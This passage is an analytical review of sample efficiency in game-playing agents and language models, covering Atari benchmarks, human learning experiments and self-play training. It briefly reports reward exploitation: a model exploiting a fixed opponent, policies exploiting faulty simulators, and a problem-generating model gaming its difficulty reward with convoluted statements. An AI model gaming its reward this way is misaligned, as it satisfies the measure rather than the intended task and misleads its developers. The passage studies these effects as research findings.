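| UniZero | 1 | 31% | 16% |
| ScaleZero | 1 | 39% | 16% |
| STORM, rerun | 26 | 114.3% | 42.5% |
| MoW | 1 | 110.4% | 37.7% |

So one network can learn many of the games almost as well as separate networks of the same family. MoW also takes up half the storage of 26 STORM models. Its mean score is 110.4%, but Boxing and Krull account for over 40% of that figure, and MoW beats the human in eight games, compared with 11 for the separate STORM models. The mean therefore does not show that one network has reached human level across Atari.

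Neither project gives much evidence that learning one game helps with another. ScaleZero's mean was only one percentage point higher and its median was lower, though Pu and colleagues take the higher mean as evidence of such transfer. MoW had 100,000 steps in each game, as the separate agents did, so it should have scored higher than they did if its experience in one game had helped much with the others. Sharing may still have brought some benefit that the smaller network cancelled out.

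MoW's design suggests that the benefit was small. It has 12 experts, three of which are active in each game, and 12 sets of image-processing networks, which it assigns to groups of games. It also receives a label for the game it is playing. When Zhang and colleagues gave an ordinary STORM network the same kind of label, it failed to learn all the games together. Removing MoW's experts hurt its performance badly, but removing the part that all the games share hurt it only a little. The researchers attribute this to the games having relatively little structure in common. MoW therefore works more like a compact set of specialists than like a player that uses what it learned in one game to play the next.

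In another experiment, on 18 simulated control tasks, Pu and colleagues did cut the number of interactions needed, by 28.5% compared with the standard version of ScaleZero. Their modified version stopped practising each task once it had reached a target score, and gained extra capacity for the remaining ones. Much of the reduction probably comes from not practising what the agent can already do, which is useful but is not the same as learning a new task faster because of earlier ones.

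### Dorner's trend study

Dorner fixed the score instead of the amount of play, and traced how the number of frames needed to reach it changed over time:

1. He collected papers that reported the median human-normalized score on 57 Atari games and included training curves.
2. He took the final score of an early agent, such as DQN, as the target.
3. He read off each curve the number of frames at which it first reached the target.
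4. For each publication date, he recorded the best result so far.
5. He fitted an exponential curve to these records, which gives a doubling time for sample efficiency.

With DQN's score as the target, sample efficiency doubled about every 11 months. With the scores of three later and mostly stronger agents as targets, the estimated doubling times were 10, 15 and 18 months. Progress was uneven, with hardly any in 2016. The most efficient agent in the study dated from 2018, and no agent had improved on it across the full set of 57 games when Dorner wrote in 2020. For the 18-month estimate, the record had changed only once in three years, so the smooth exponential curve fits poorly.

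As agents became more efficient, researchers also gave them far more data. The largest amount of play per game rose from 200 million frames in 2015 to 90 billion in 2020, doubling about every seven months. This is one reason high scores alone are weak evidence of better learning. Dorner estimates that the best median score doubled every 12 months when agents could use any number of frames, but only every 23 months when they were limited to 200 million. He concludes that roughly half of the progress in scores came from using more samples, and the rest from better algorithms and more computation, which his data cannot separate. He warns that both trends rest on few data points.

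Some of the gains in efficiency came from retuning an old agent. According to Dorner, retuning made Rainbow more than ten times as sample-efficient at a given median score. At a doubling time of 11 months, a tenfold gain would normally take about three years. Researchers can't keep getting gains of this size from retuning, and good settings for one task often don't carry over to another. Trends that include such gains may overstate how quickly learning methods were improving.

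The study has other weaknesses, several of which Dorner lists himself. Published curves often stop short of the scores reported in the same papers. The gap is especially large for DQN, the starting point of the trend, which may make later progress look faster than it was. He also counts only the samples used in the final training run. Developers use many more to choose an agent's settings, so an agent reported to train in 100,000 steps may have taken millions to develop.

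### The 500-fold comparison

People often summarize this progress by comparing DQN with EfficientZero, which appeared six years later and needed 500 times less play to reach a similar median score. Since 500 is just under 2⁹, sample efficiency doubled almost nine times in 72 months, or about once every eight months.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the two endpoints. DQN's developers trained it on 200 million frames, but it may not have needed them all. Dorner notes that its training curve leaves it unclear whether more frames would have helped at all. If DQN had come close to its final score after 100 million frames, the factor would be 250 and the doubling time nine months. The date of the second endpoint matters more. Atari 100k's budget is still 400,000 frames, so if the comparison used a 2026 agent with that budget, the factor would still be 500, but over 11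 years, or one doubling about every 15 months. This probably understates progress, since the newest agents may reach DQN's median before they have used all their frames.

The trend also cannot continue for long. Another 500-fold reduction by 2027 would leave 800 frames, or about 13 seconds of play. An agent would have 200 steps to learn to interpret the screen, discover what up to 18 actions do and match DQN. Six years later, it would have less than half a step. Dorner found the same problem in a simulated walking task, where extrapolating his fitted trend implied that an agent would learn to walk from a single sample within six and a half years. An agent that had already learned from other games might need very little play to learn a new one, but then its earlier experience should be counted too.

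The difference between the eight-month figure and Dorner's 10 to 18 months doesn't show whether EfficientZero broke the earlier trend, because the two rates come from different games and different measurements. Over six years, Dorner's doubling times imply a gain of between 16 and about 150 times, well short of 500. But his figures are for 57 games, while the 500-fold comparison is for 26 and leaves out the hardest games to explore. An agent needs less play to reach a given median on an easier set of games, whatever its method. Dorner's study also measures when each agent first reached a target, while the 500-fold figure compares two training budgets. To find out whether the trend broke, researchers would have to run old and new agents on the same games and record how many frames each takes to reach the same score.

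## Experiments that compare people and game agents

Atari score tables set the human score at 100% but don't show how quickly the person learned or what they already knew. DeepMind compared its DQN agent with a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. Atari 100k allows agents the same amount of play, which makes the comparison seem equal. Researchers have examined this comparison by timing people on unfamiliar games and changing what players know before they start.

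### How fast people learn

Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, in *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), gave people recruited online an Atari game they had never played. Frostbite had 71 players, Venture 18, Amidar 19 and Stargunner 19. Their only instructions were to use the arrow keys and space bar and to work out the rest. Everyone had to play for at least 15 minutes and could earn a bonus for high scores. Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, eventually outscored people in Amidar and Stargunner but not in the other two games.

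People beat random play within the first minute. In all four games, they took a few minutes to pass the score that Double DQN reached after 115 hours of play. They reached the tester's level within the 15 minutes in every game except Amidar. The curves somewhat overstate people's performance, because they show each player's best score so far, while the tester's figure is an average over about 20 games.

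In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and must get inside before time runs out. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, made it a test case for human-like learning. DQN scored less than 10% of the tester's result after 924 hours of play. A later variant did much better, but slowly:

| Play by the improved DQN | Share of the tester's score |
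|---|---|
| 2 hours | under 3.5% |
| 116 hours | 19% |
| 231 hours | 46% |
| Full training | 83% |

Random play scores about 1.5% of the human tester's 4,335 points. Agents have improved a great deal, and BBF scores more than half of the tester's total after two hours of play.

Two members of Lake's team also tried the game after watching about two minutes of expert play on YouTube. One scored 3,520 points after roughly 5 minutes of practice and 7,810 after 15. The other scored 4,060 after about 5 minutes and 6,710 within 20. The test was informal, both players already had a view on how people learn, and scores vary a lot between single games. But the results suggest that a person needs less practice than the tester's two hours. At 15 steps per second, 15 minutes is 13,500 steps, so an agent that took all 100,000 steps to reach 7,810 points would need about seven times as many samples as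 the first player. This comparison doesn't account for what the player already knew.

### Watching or reading first

Tsividis and colleagues ran a controlled version of the YouTube test. One group watched an 86-second video of a good game, and another read Frostbite's original instruction manual. A third group played with the birds, fish, crabs and clams blurred, so they could see the objects but not identify them.

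| Condition | Players | Average score in first game | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal play | 71 | 356 | 167–545 |
| Creatures blurred | 63 | 417 | 216–618 |
| Watched a game first | 72 | 1,144 | 683–1,605 |
| Read the manual first | 72 | 1,848 | 1,144–2,552 |

Players without help needed about five minutes to reach 1,000 points. A video or a few pages of text saved players several minutes of play, and neither counts as a sample.

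Viewers could have copied the moves they saw, but the manual contains no moves to copy. Tsividis and colleagues take the manual's effect as a hint that people build a mental model of the game and use it to plan. That is plausible, but the manual also explains the goal, and knowing the goal would help any learner.

Blurring the creatures made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that specific knowledge of things such as birds matters little, and that people rely on broader expectations about objects. Frostbite's birds, for example, can push a person into the water, unlike real birds. However, the intervals are wide enough to be consistent with a moderate effect, and the water, ice floes and igloo were still easy to recognize in the blurred version.

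### Removing familiar cues

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and takes it to a door. The only reward comes at the end, which makes exploration hard in the same way as in Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers then hid information from players by changing how the game looked or responded, but kept the underlying layout and the shortest route to the door. A new group of 120 people played each version without knowing the goal.

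| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace objects, hiding their meaning | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textured background hides what players can stand on or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for monsters | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured background, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
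| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues about objects hidden together | over 20 | 40 |
| Screen turned sideways, so gravity pulls across it | about 3 | more than original |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 | more than original |

Players worked out what to do, and in what order, from what the objects meant. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but only 42 of 120 did so in the version with plain blocks.

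Dubey and colleagues argue that general assumptions matter even more than specific knowledge such as "keys open doors". Two of these assumptions are that things that stand out are worth visiting and that things that look alike behave alike. The ranking depends on how the slowdown is measured. Replacing the game's objects with plain blocks added 2.5 minutes to players' time, and hiding the blocks among decoys added another 3.4, so the general assumption seems to matter more. But the plain blocks multiplied the time by 2.4 and the decoys by only a further 1.8, which reverses the order. Both kinds of knowledge clearly help, but the results don't establish which helps more.

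With all the visual cues hidden, people wandered almost at random and visited about nine times as many positions as in the original game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Many players said they could finish only by memorizing the game. If the people who quit were slower than average, the completion time of over 20 minutes is an underestimate.

These results seem to conflict with those from the blurred version of Frostbite, where hiding what objects were had no visible effect. The games' scoring may explain the difference. Frostbite awards points for each active ice floe, so players soon learn what is worth doing even if they can't recognize the fish. In Dubey's game, players score nothing until they bring the key to the door, so those who can't recognize either object have little to guide them.

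### How the agent coped

The altered versions might simply have been harder to see. To check, Dubey and colleagues gave some of them to a reinforcement learning agent, which had no knowledge of keys or ladders to begin with. The full game was too large for the best agents of the time, so the researchers used a smaller one. A3C, a standard method, did not come close to solving the smaller game after 10 million steps, so they used an agent with a built-in curiosity reward for exploring.

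Hiding meanings, adding decoys or disguising the platforms did not significantly change how long the agent took. Making similar things look different nearly doubled that time. The researchers attribute this to the agent's convolutional network, which applies the same filters to every part of the image and so treats similar-looking things alike even before training. An untrained network therefore has some prior knowledge built into its design.

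This is reasonable evidence that the human slowdown came mostly from lost knowledge rather than cluttered screens, but each average covers only five successful runs, too few to rule out a modest effect. The agent also never played the version that slowed people most, which hid all the cues at once.

People playing that version could still use prior knowledge. Objects still fell down, and the left arrow still moved the character left. Players could also see, remember where they had died, and assume that a game has a goal. The researchers then made a harder version with gravity reversed and the keys scrambled. They had great difficulty finishing it themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

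Prior knowledge can also mislead players. In another small game, with a robot, a princess and hidden rewards, 30 people went straight to the princess and ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### EMPA: an agent with general knowledge built in

If general knowledge about objects explains much of people's speed, a program that starts with such knowledge should learn quickly too. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built one called EMPA, the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent. It works as follows:

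1. EMPA receives a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, so it doesn't have to learn to see.
2. It considers possible rulebooks for the game. A rulebook states how each type of object moves, what happens when two types touch, and which type must disappear for the player to win or lose.
3. It rates each rulebook by how well it accounts for what has happened so far.
4. It uses the best rulebook as a simulator and searches for a plan. The plan may aim to win, or to bring together two types of object that EMPA has not yet seen touch.
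5. It acts, observes the result and updates its ratings.

The third step is Bayesian inference:

P(rulebook | observations, actions) ∝ P(observations | rulebook, actions) × P(rulebook).

EMPA initially treats all rulebooks as equally likely. It also assumes that objects of one type always behave the same way, so one contact can be enough to learn a rule. If one brown block moves when the player pushes it, EMPA predicts that every brown block will move when pushed. A neural network usually has to adjust its weights over many contacts to learn the same rule.

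The researchers tested EMPA on 90 games, all variants of 27 designs that are simpler than most Atari games. In Bait, for instance, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key that unlocks the exit. Each of 300 people played six games, which gave 20 players per game. Everything appeared as blocks of plain colour, and the colours differed between players, so people could not rely on pictures of keys or monsters.

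The measure of learning efficiency was

κ = (levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken).

A player who wins all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 0.005. A player who wins two levels in the same number of steps scores 0.0008, less than a sixth as much, because the score is proportional to the square of the number of levels won.

EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency in 79 of the 90 games, and ahead of people in about two-thirds of them. "Human-level" is a loose description for individual games, since EMPA could be several times less efficient than people and still fall within that range. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and more than 1,000 times less efficient in 45, and Rainbow did no better on average.

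Those last figures exaggerate how badly neural networks learn. People usually finished a game within 1,000 actions, when both agents were still programmed to act at random. The comparison also predates EfficientZero and BBF. The programs had unlimited time to plan because the games waited for their actions, whereas the games kept moving for people whether or not they pressed a key.

EMPA needed good exploration and planning as well as its built-in knowledge. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced its directed exploration with random exploration, it failed badly in many games. It also could not win any level of some games when they removed parts of its planning.

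EMPA's results support the claim that, with the right prior knowledge, a few hundred steps contain enough information to learn these games. For games with ten types of object, EMPA chooses among more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ rulebooks, but about 125 perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough to identify one, which makes the result less surprising.

EMPA does not learn by training a neural network, so its results are not evidence about deep learning. They don't show that a network could acquire EMPA's assumptions from experience, or how much experience that would take. EMPA's knowledge also fits its test unusually well, because its rulebooks use a subset of the language the games were written in. Chollet's formula would count that as a large prior. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work as well in environments that fit EMPA's assumptions less closely.

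### Unequal starting points

A reviewer of Lake and colleagues' article objected that people and DQN are not solving the same task, because a person meets a new game after years of related problems, while the network begins with random weights. Lake and colleagues agree, and say this difference is their point. They argue that people never start from scratch, and that machines that learn like people will also need prior knowledge.

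Both sides accept that a person's two hours of play and an agent's two hours aren't equivalent, but they can still draw different conclusions about an agent that matches the human score. One conclusion is that the agent did remarkably well without help. In two hours it learned to pick out the ball on the screen, learned what each action does, and caught up with an adult who could do all this before starting. On this view, equal sample counts understate how well the agent learns.

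The human and agent sample-efficiency figures measure different things. The human figure is the amount of play a person needs to add one game to everything they already know, while the agent's figure is the amount needed to build a player for that game alone.

The first view fairly praises the agent, but it can't support the claim that the agent learns as well as a person, because nobody can measure how a person would learn from a random start. The second view is therefore the safer reading of a score table. Equal sample counts don't imply equal learning ability, and either the agent or the person could be the better learner.

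Dubey's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap prior knowledge might explain. In the study's first small game, people needed about 3,000 inputs and the curious agent about 4 million, or 1,300 times as many. Hiding the meaning of objects raised the human figure to 6,500. If hiding every visual cue had slowed people elevenfold, as it did in the larger game, they would have needed about 33,000 inputs, and the agent would still have needed about 120 times as many. The remaining gap could come from knowledge that people kept, a better way of learning, or both. The agent also predates EfficientZero, so a modern one might narrow the gap considerably.

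Cultured neurons avoid part of the problem because they have no life experience to draw on. Habibollahi, Khajehnejad and colleagues (2023), in *Biological Neurons vs Deep Reinforcement Learning*, connected human and mouse brain cells to a simplified Pong. Over 20-minute sessions, or about 70 rallies, the cells improved more than DQN and two other standard algorithms. But 70 rallies are far too few for those algorithms to learn much, and the test included no agent designed to learn from small amounts of data. In a fuller account, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) report that all three algorithms overtook the cells after tens of thousands of rallies. Several of the researchers work for Cortical Labs, which develops the system. The comparison adds little to what the human experiments show about game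 agents.

A fairer test would first give the machine a comparable background. Lake and colleagues describe such a test outside games, where people and machines must recognize a new handwritten character from a single example. After training on five alphabets, the best neural networks of 2015 had an error rate of 23%, compared with 4% for people. After training on 30 alphabets, their error rate was still two to three times that of people. Training on more alphabets therefore narrowed the gap, though people usually know only one or a few.

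Byrnes makes a similar point about driving. He accepts that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of lessons with the training of a self-driving car, because the teenager has years of other experience. But he argues that no existing general learning algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If he is right, prior knowledge explains why people learn a new task quickly, but not how they acquire such widely useful knowledge.

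Lake and colleagues describe Actor-Mimic, a 2016 system that was an early attempt to give an Atari agent such a background. It learned 13 games by imitating expert networks, with about 18.5 hours of play per game, or 240 hours in total. In a new game, it could then reach scores after one or two million frames that would otherwise have taken four or five million, which saved roughly 14 hours of play. At that rate, it would have had to learn about 17 more games to save as many hours as its earlier training had taken. By comparison, the time a person spends learning in childhood helps with everything they learn afterwards.

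## How self-taught game agents differ from models trained on text

People learn a new game quickly partly because they bring years of other experience to it. Among machines, text-trained models come closest to having such a background. They first learn to predict trillions of words of human writing, and can then often pick up a new task from one or two examples. EfficientZero and BBF instead start with random weights and learn one game at a time from two hours of their own play. Which kind of system is more sample-efficient depends on whether the initial training on text is included and on what counts as a unit of data. Developers have begun to combine the two kinds of training.

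### Predicting people and playing to win

A text-trained model works with *tokens*, pieces of text about four characters long. In the first and largest stage of its training, it predicts each token in a document from the ones before it. The loss for one token is

ℓ = −log₂ p,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token the writer actually used. If the model gives "mat" a probability of 1/4 after "the cat sat on the", the loss is 2 bits, and if training raises the probability to 1/2, the loss falls to 1 bit. Every token brings a correction of this kind.

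Training to predict people and training to win can favor different moves. Suppose a model trains on records of amateur chess games, and in one position 70% of the amateurs make a losing move. The best possible predictor gives that move a probability of 0.7. A self-play program that makes the same move tends to lose, so training makes the move less likely.

A text-trained model can still do better than the people it learned from. If 60% of amateurs find the right move and the rest make various mistakes, a model that always picks the most probable move will play the right one. It can also combine facts known to different people. But learning only to predict human moves doesn't favour a good move that hardly anyone plays, whereas AlphaZero could learn such moves from its search and the results of its games against itself.

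Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, describes self-play methods as learning to select their own training examples. When a program starts to play an opening more often, it gets more data about that opening. A text-trained model has no such influence in its first stage of training, because its developers choose the text. But self-play can also leave a program weak in positions that its own games rarely reach, as happened with KataGo.

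| | Self-taught game agent | Text-trained model in its first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Source of data | Its own play | Text that people wrote |
| Training signal | Score or result | Probability of the writer's next token |
| Choice of data | Follows from the agent's actions | Made by developers |
| Going beyond human sources | Possible wherever the game can be scored | Possible by combining sources and avoiding rare errors |
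| Use on new tasks | Usually needs new training | Often works from instructions or examples |
| Unit of data | A step, with a new screen and a reward | A token |

The units in the last row are not interchangeable. A token differs from a game agent's sample because nothing the model does affects which token comes next. A step in Atari also provides a whole screen, while a token carries only a few bits. Dividing 15 trillion tokens by 100,000 steps gives 150 million, but that number doesn't measure how much better the game agent learns.

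### Why games suit self-play

The rules of chess determine who won, immediately and with no extra work. They also define the whole game, so a computer can simulate it perfectly and restart it at any time. AlphaZero played nearly 1,400 training games of chess per second, and what it learned applied directly to real matches.

Most work has no exact measure of success and no simulator that can run many trials quickly. A school that changes how it teaches mathematics may wait a year for the exam results, and people can still disagree about whether exam results were the right aim. A head teacher who tried one change every year for 40 years would have only 40 results, many affected by other events. Simulated pupils would help only if they behaved like real ones, and a program could learn to exploit any difference, as policies did in the faulty models of Pong.

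Programming and formal mathematics are closer to chess, because a computer can run a program against tests or check every step of a proof. These checks cover only part of what people want, though, because a program can pass its tests and still solve the wrong problem or be hard to maintain.

Even when a game has an unambiguous winner and a fast simulator, self-play alone may not be enough. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, first imitated 971,000 human games, or about 18.5 years of play at ten minutes a game. It then reached Grandmaster level through self-play, estimated at about 13,000 to 60,000 years of game time. The human games gave AlphaStar a starting point from which it could improve by playing against itself, and developers now use text in much the same way.

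### A child's words and a model's tokens

A common estimate is that a child has heard about 100 million words by age 12. This is a generous round number. Recordings of young children suggest a few million words from adults per year, which would give tens of millions by that age. Developers of leading open models report training on about 15 to 40 trillion tokens. The gap is therefore

- 15 trillion ÷ 100 million = 150,000
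- 40 trillion ÷ 100 million = 400,000

A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so the corrected ratios are roughly 110,000 and 300,000, both more than five orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A June 2026 essay about the sample-efficiency gap puts the difference at roughly four orders of magnitude, or only 10,000. At about 8.3 million words a year, the child would need some 1.35 million years to hear even the smaller body of text.

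This ratio compares amounts of data, not performance. Sample efficiency has to be measured at a stated level of skill on a stated task, and a 12-year-old and a language model have different skills. The model can discuss contract law in several languages, which no child could learn from ordinary conversation. It would have needed far less text to match a child's command of grammar. The child, however, may reason well about a physical situation that appears in the model's training data only as a description. The gap of five orders of magnitude is therefore a fair reason to suspect that people learn language more efficiently, but it overstates the difference on any skill that people and models share.

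### Adding what a child sees

Children also learn from much more than words. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared the data from a child's eyes with a text corpus in 2024, and his assumptions imply about 170 times as much visual data as text by age 12. The June 2026 essay corrects several of his figures:

1. The optic nerve of each eye has about a million fibres. At roughly 10 bits per second each, they carry 10 million bits per second.
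2. The second eye sees mostly the same scene, so the essay adds only 20% for it, giving 12 million bits per second.
3. Twelve years contain about 200 million waking seconds, for a total of 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits.
4. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of information per token, contains 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits.

The visual total is therefore 15 times the text total, but this ratio depends heavily on the assumptions. With a 15-trillion-token corpus, it would be 40. Counting each token as 16 bits, the amount a computer typically uses to store one, instead of 4 bits would reduce the ratio from 15 to about 4. The figure of 10 bits per fibre comes from guinea-pig retinas and assumes that the fibres carry independent information.

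The figure of 15 is also based on unequal measures of text and vision. The text total is close to what ideal compression would leave, but the visual total still includes much of the repetition in what a child sees, such as the same bedroom every morning. If removing that repetition shrank the visual total fifteenfold, the two totals would be equal. A child's total input may therefore be comparable to a model's, but the calculation is too rough to show which is larger.

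Byrnes doubts that all this visual data explains why people learn well. People born blind, and even deafblind people, are about as intelligent and competent as anyone else, except at tasks that directly require the missing sense. He believes, but hasn't checked, that vision makes up over 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain. If so, people born blind would learn from at most 2.4 × 10¹³ bits of sensory data by age 12, about 15% as much as the text corpus a model trains on.

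The June 2026 essay contains a different guess, that hearing, touch and the body's sense of its own position might double the total. On that guess, a blind child would still receive about 15 times as much data as the text corpus contains. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 100, so they don't settle how much data a blind child gets. Byrnes's evidence still counts strongly against the idea that visual data in particular makes people intelligent. He also points out that a fair count would include the images many recent models train on.

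### In-context learning

Text-trained models also have a second kind of sample efficiency, *in-context learning*, which means adapting to new information in the prompt without changing the model's weights. Suppose a user defines ⊕ as "multiply, then add one", gives one example, 3 ⊕ 4 = 13, and asks for 5 ⊕ 6. A good model answers 31. It can also use an unfamiliar programming library after reading the documentation once, or follow the conventions in a set of files.

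As the model processes the prompt, each layer combines information from earlier tokens, so the example changes how the model handles the question. Some researchers have proposed that this computation works much like a few steps of ordinary training, but others dispute this. The change disappears when the conversation ends unless somebody stores the information or trains the model on it.

This ability is expensive to acquire and cheap to use. The cost of learning T tasks can be written as

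total data = D₀ + T × k,

where D₀ is the data used in training and k is the number of tokens needed to explain each new task. If D₀ is 15 trillion and k is 1,000, one task costs just over 15 trillion tokens. Spread over a billion tasks, it costs about 16,000 tokens each. Separately trained Atari agents have no D₀ but pay 100,000 steps for every game, however many they have already learned.

Counting only k gives a figure comparable to a person's 15 minutes with a new Atari game, since both leave out earlier learning. That count suits a user who wants a task done today, but a comparison of learning algorithms must also include D₀. Neither count predicts how well the model will do on tasks unlike anything in its training. One way to test this is with unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover.

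### Checkable tasks without human questions

After training a model on text, many developers train it further by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model writes a solution, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful solutions more likely. This became a central part of training the leading models during 2025. With this method, the model doesn't have to imitate people's solutions, but people usually still supply the questions.

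Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed the human questions too. One model both proposes and solves programming puzzles, starting from a single trivial example. It might propose a program that doubles a number and adds one, with 3 as the input. The computer runs the program and gets 7. This gives three kinds of puzzle:

- Given the program and the input 3, predict the output.
- Given the program and the output 7, find an input that produces it.
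- Given some inputs and outputs, with a short description, write the program.

The computer rejects programs that fail, use certain unsafe functions or give different outputs when run twice. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer earns 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, but earns nothing if the solver always or never succeeds. Zhao and colleagues say this rewards moderate difficulty most, but the formula gives the highest reward to the hardest puzzles that remain solvable. With eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.875 for a puzzle solved once and 0.5 for one solved four times.

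Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, used something closer to AlphaZero's self-play. One model plays both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simple poker game with three cards, and a negotiation game. It gets a reward only when the game ends, and writes out its reasoning before each move. Both projects then tested their models on problems that people had written. The benchmark sets differ, so only the changes within each row are comparable:

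| Training | Starting model | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion weights | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Absolute Zero | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| SPIRAL | Qwen3-Base, 4 billion | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| SPIRAL | Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8 billion | 23.9 | 25.9 |
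| SPIRAL | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 60.4 | 61.8 |

Self-play has given language models broader transfer than any Atari agent has shown. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen coder gained 15.2 points in mathematics from practising programming puzzles, and another model improved at school and university problems by playing tic-tac-toe and poker.

Much of the gain from self-play probably depends on what the models had learned beforehand. "Zero data" in *Absolute Zero* means no human data in the self-play stage, but every starting model had already been trained on enormous amounts of text. Larger Qwen models gained more, Llama gained little from either Absolute Zero or SPIRAL, and a model already trained to reason gained only 1.4 points from SPIRAL. If the games taught reasoning from scratch, the gains should depend less on the starting model. Self-play seems to have made the models better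 at using reasoning they had partly learned from text.

The 4-billion-weight Qwen model reached 39.7 without self-play by imitating 25,000 games of a stronger model. That gain was just over half of SPIRAL's full improvement. When Liu and colleagues trained a model against a fixed opponent, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores improved less than with a changing opponent. They take this as a sign that the model had learned to exploit the fixed opponent.

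### When self-made problems stop helping

AlphaZero's opponent gets harder to beat only by playing better, but a program that invents problems can also earn rewards for ones that are difficult in useless ways. Bailey, Wen and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), over a long training run on 3,323 mathematical statements written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

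The system gives three roles to copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The Solver attempts proofs. For each statement the Solver hasn't proved, the Conjecturer writes a simpler, related one for practice. The Guide scores the new statement for relevance and clarity. The Conjecturer's reward is this score multiplied by a reward for difficulty, so it gets little reward for a hard problem that is irrelevant or unclear.

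Without the Guide, the Conjecturer ended up writing long statements joined by "or". Over 80% of its problems had this form, compared with under 10% of the original statements. The Solver could prove more of the Conjecturer's problems and had more practice material, but it proved fewer of the original statements. A fitted curve predicts that the system would eventually solve 67.1% of the originals with the Guide and 65.5% without it. The researchers advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, so the Guide's benefit is modest. Basing the practice problems on unsolved statements mattered more. When the problems were not based on them, the system did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

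After 200 rounds, the small model had proved more of the statements than a model with 671 billion weights did in four attempts each. But the comparison favors the small model, which had generated 6.3 million proofs during training, including proofs of its practice problems, or about 1,900 per original statement. It was also training on the same statements used in the comparison. The result is good evidence that self-play can keep finding proofs for longer, but it doesn't show that the small model is better at proving theorems. People were also still involved, because the researchers repeatedly read the invented problems and adjusted the Guide's instructions to penalize bad ones.

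Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) found similar instability in *Survive or Collapse*, which separates the reward from the filter that decides which invented tasks enter training. A strict filter kept training stable with every reward they tried, even one that only measured whether the model agreed with itself, and none of them kept it stable without the filter. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) summarizes this result as showing that training collapses by default when either the filter or the reward fails, a stronger claim than Pu and colleagues make. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, propose rewarding diversity as another way to avoid needlessly complicated theorems.

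These methods are spreading to other tasks where a computer can check the answers. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) applies the idea to turning practical planning problems into equations that existing software can solve. When a computer can't check the answers this way, another language model can act as judge, but *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* notes that the judge's competence then limits the quality of the reward. Bailey and colleagues are more hopeful, because people learn from problems they set themselves even though they can only check their answers imperfectly. This shows that some learners don't need perfect checking, though a person who practises badly can also ask a teacher or try the skill in the world.

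### Dreamer 4: learning a game from recordings

Text-trained models learn mainly from what people have left behind. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, applied the same principle to Minecraft. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned to find diamonds without playing the real game during training. It had 2,541 hours of recordings of paid human players, with their mouse and keyboard actions. Training had three stages:

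1. A network learned to predict how the screen changes after each action.
2. It then learned to predict the players' actions and the rewards for 20 tasks, such as making particular tools.
3. A policy practised inside the learned model and kept improving without contact with the real game.

Dreamer 4 played 1,000 one-hour test games, starting each with nothing in a randomly generated world. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of the games and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent built on a general vision and language model and trained to imitate the players made the pickaxe in 11%. Experienced people take about 20 minutes on average to get a diamond, so Dreamer 4 remains far below them. The policy did better after the third stage than after imitation alone, which supports practice in a learned model.

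Before Dreamer 4, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reported that every DreamerV3 agent trained on Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps of its own play, with no human data. At 20 steps per second, that would be about 1,390 hours. Dreamer 4 used more hours of play, but people supplied all of them. The tests differ too much to rank the two agents by those hours.

Sample efficiency can't be defined as 1/S for Dreamer 4, which learned from recordings and collected no samples of its own, so S is zero. Learning without collecting samples is useful in practice, because a half-trained robot can break things while it collects them. But a measure of how well the agent learns has to count the recordings as data.

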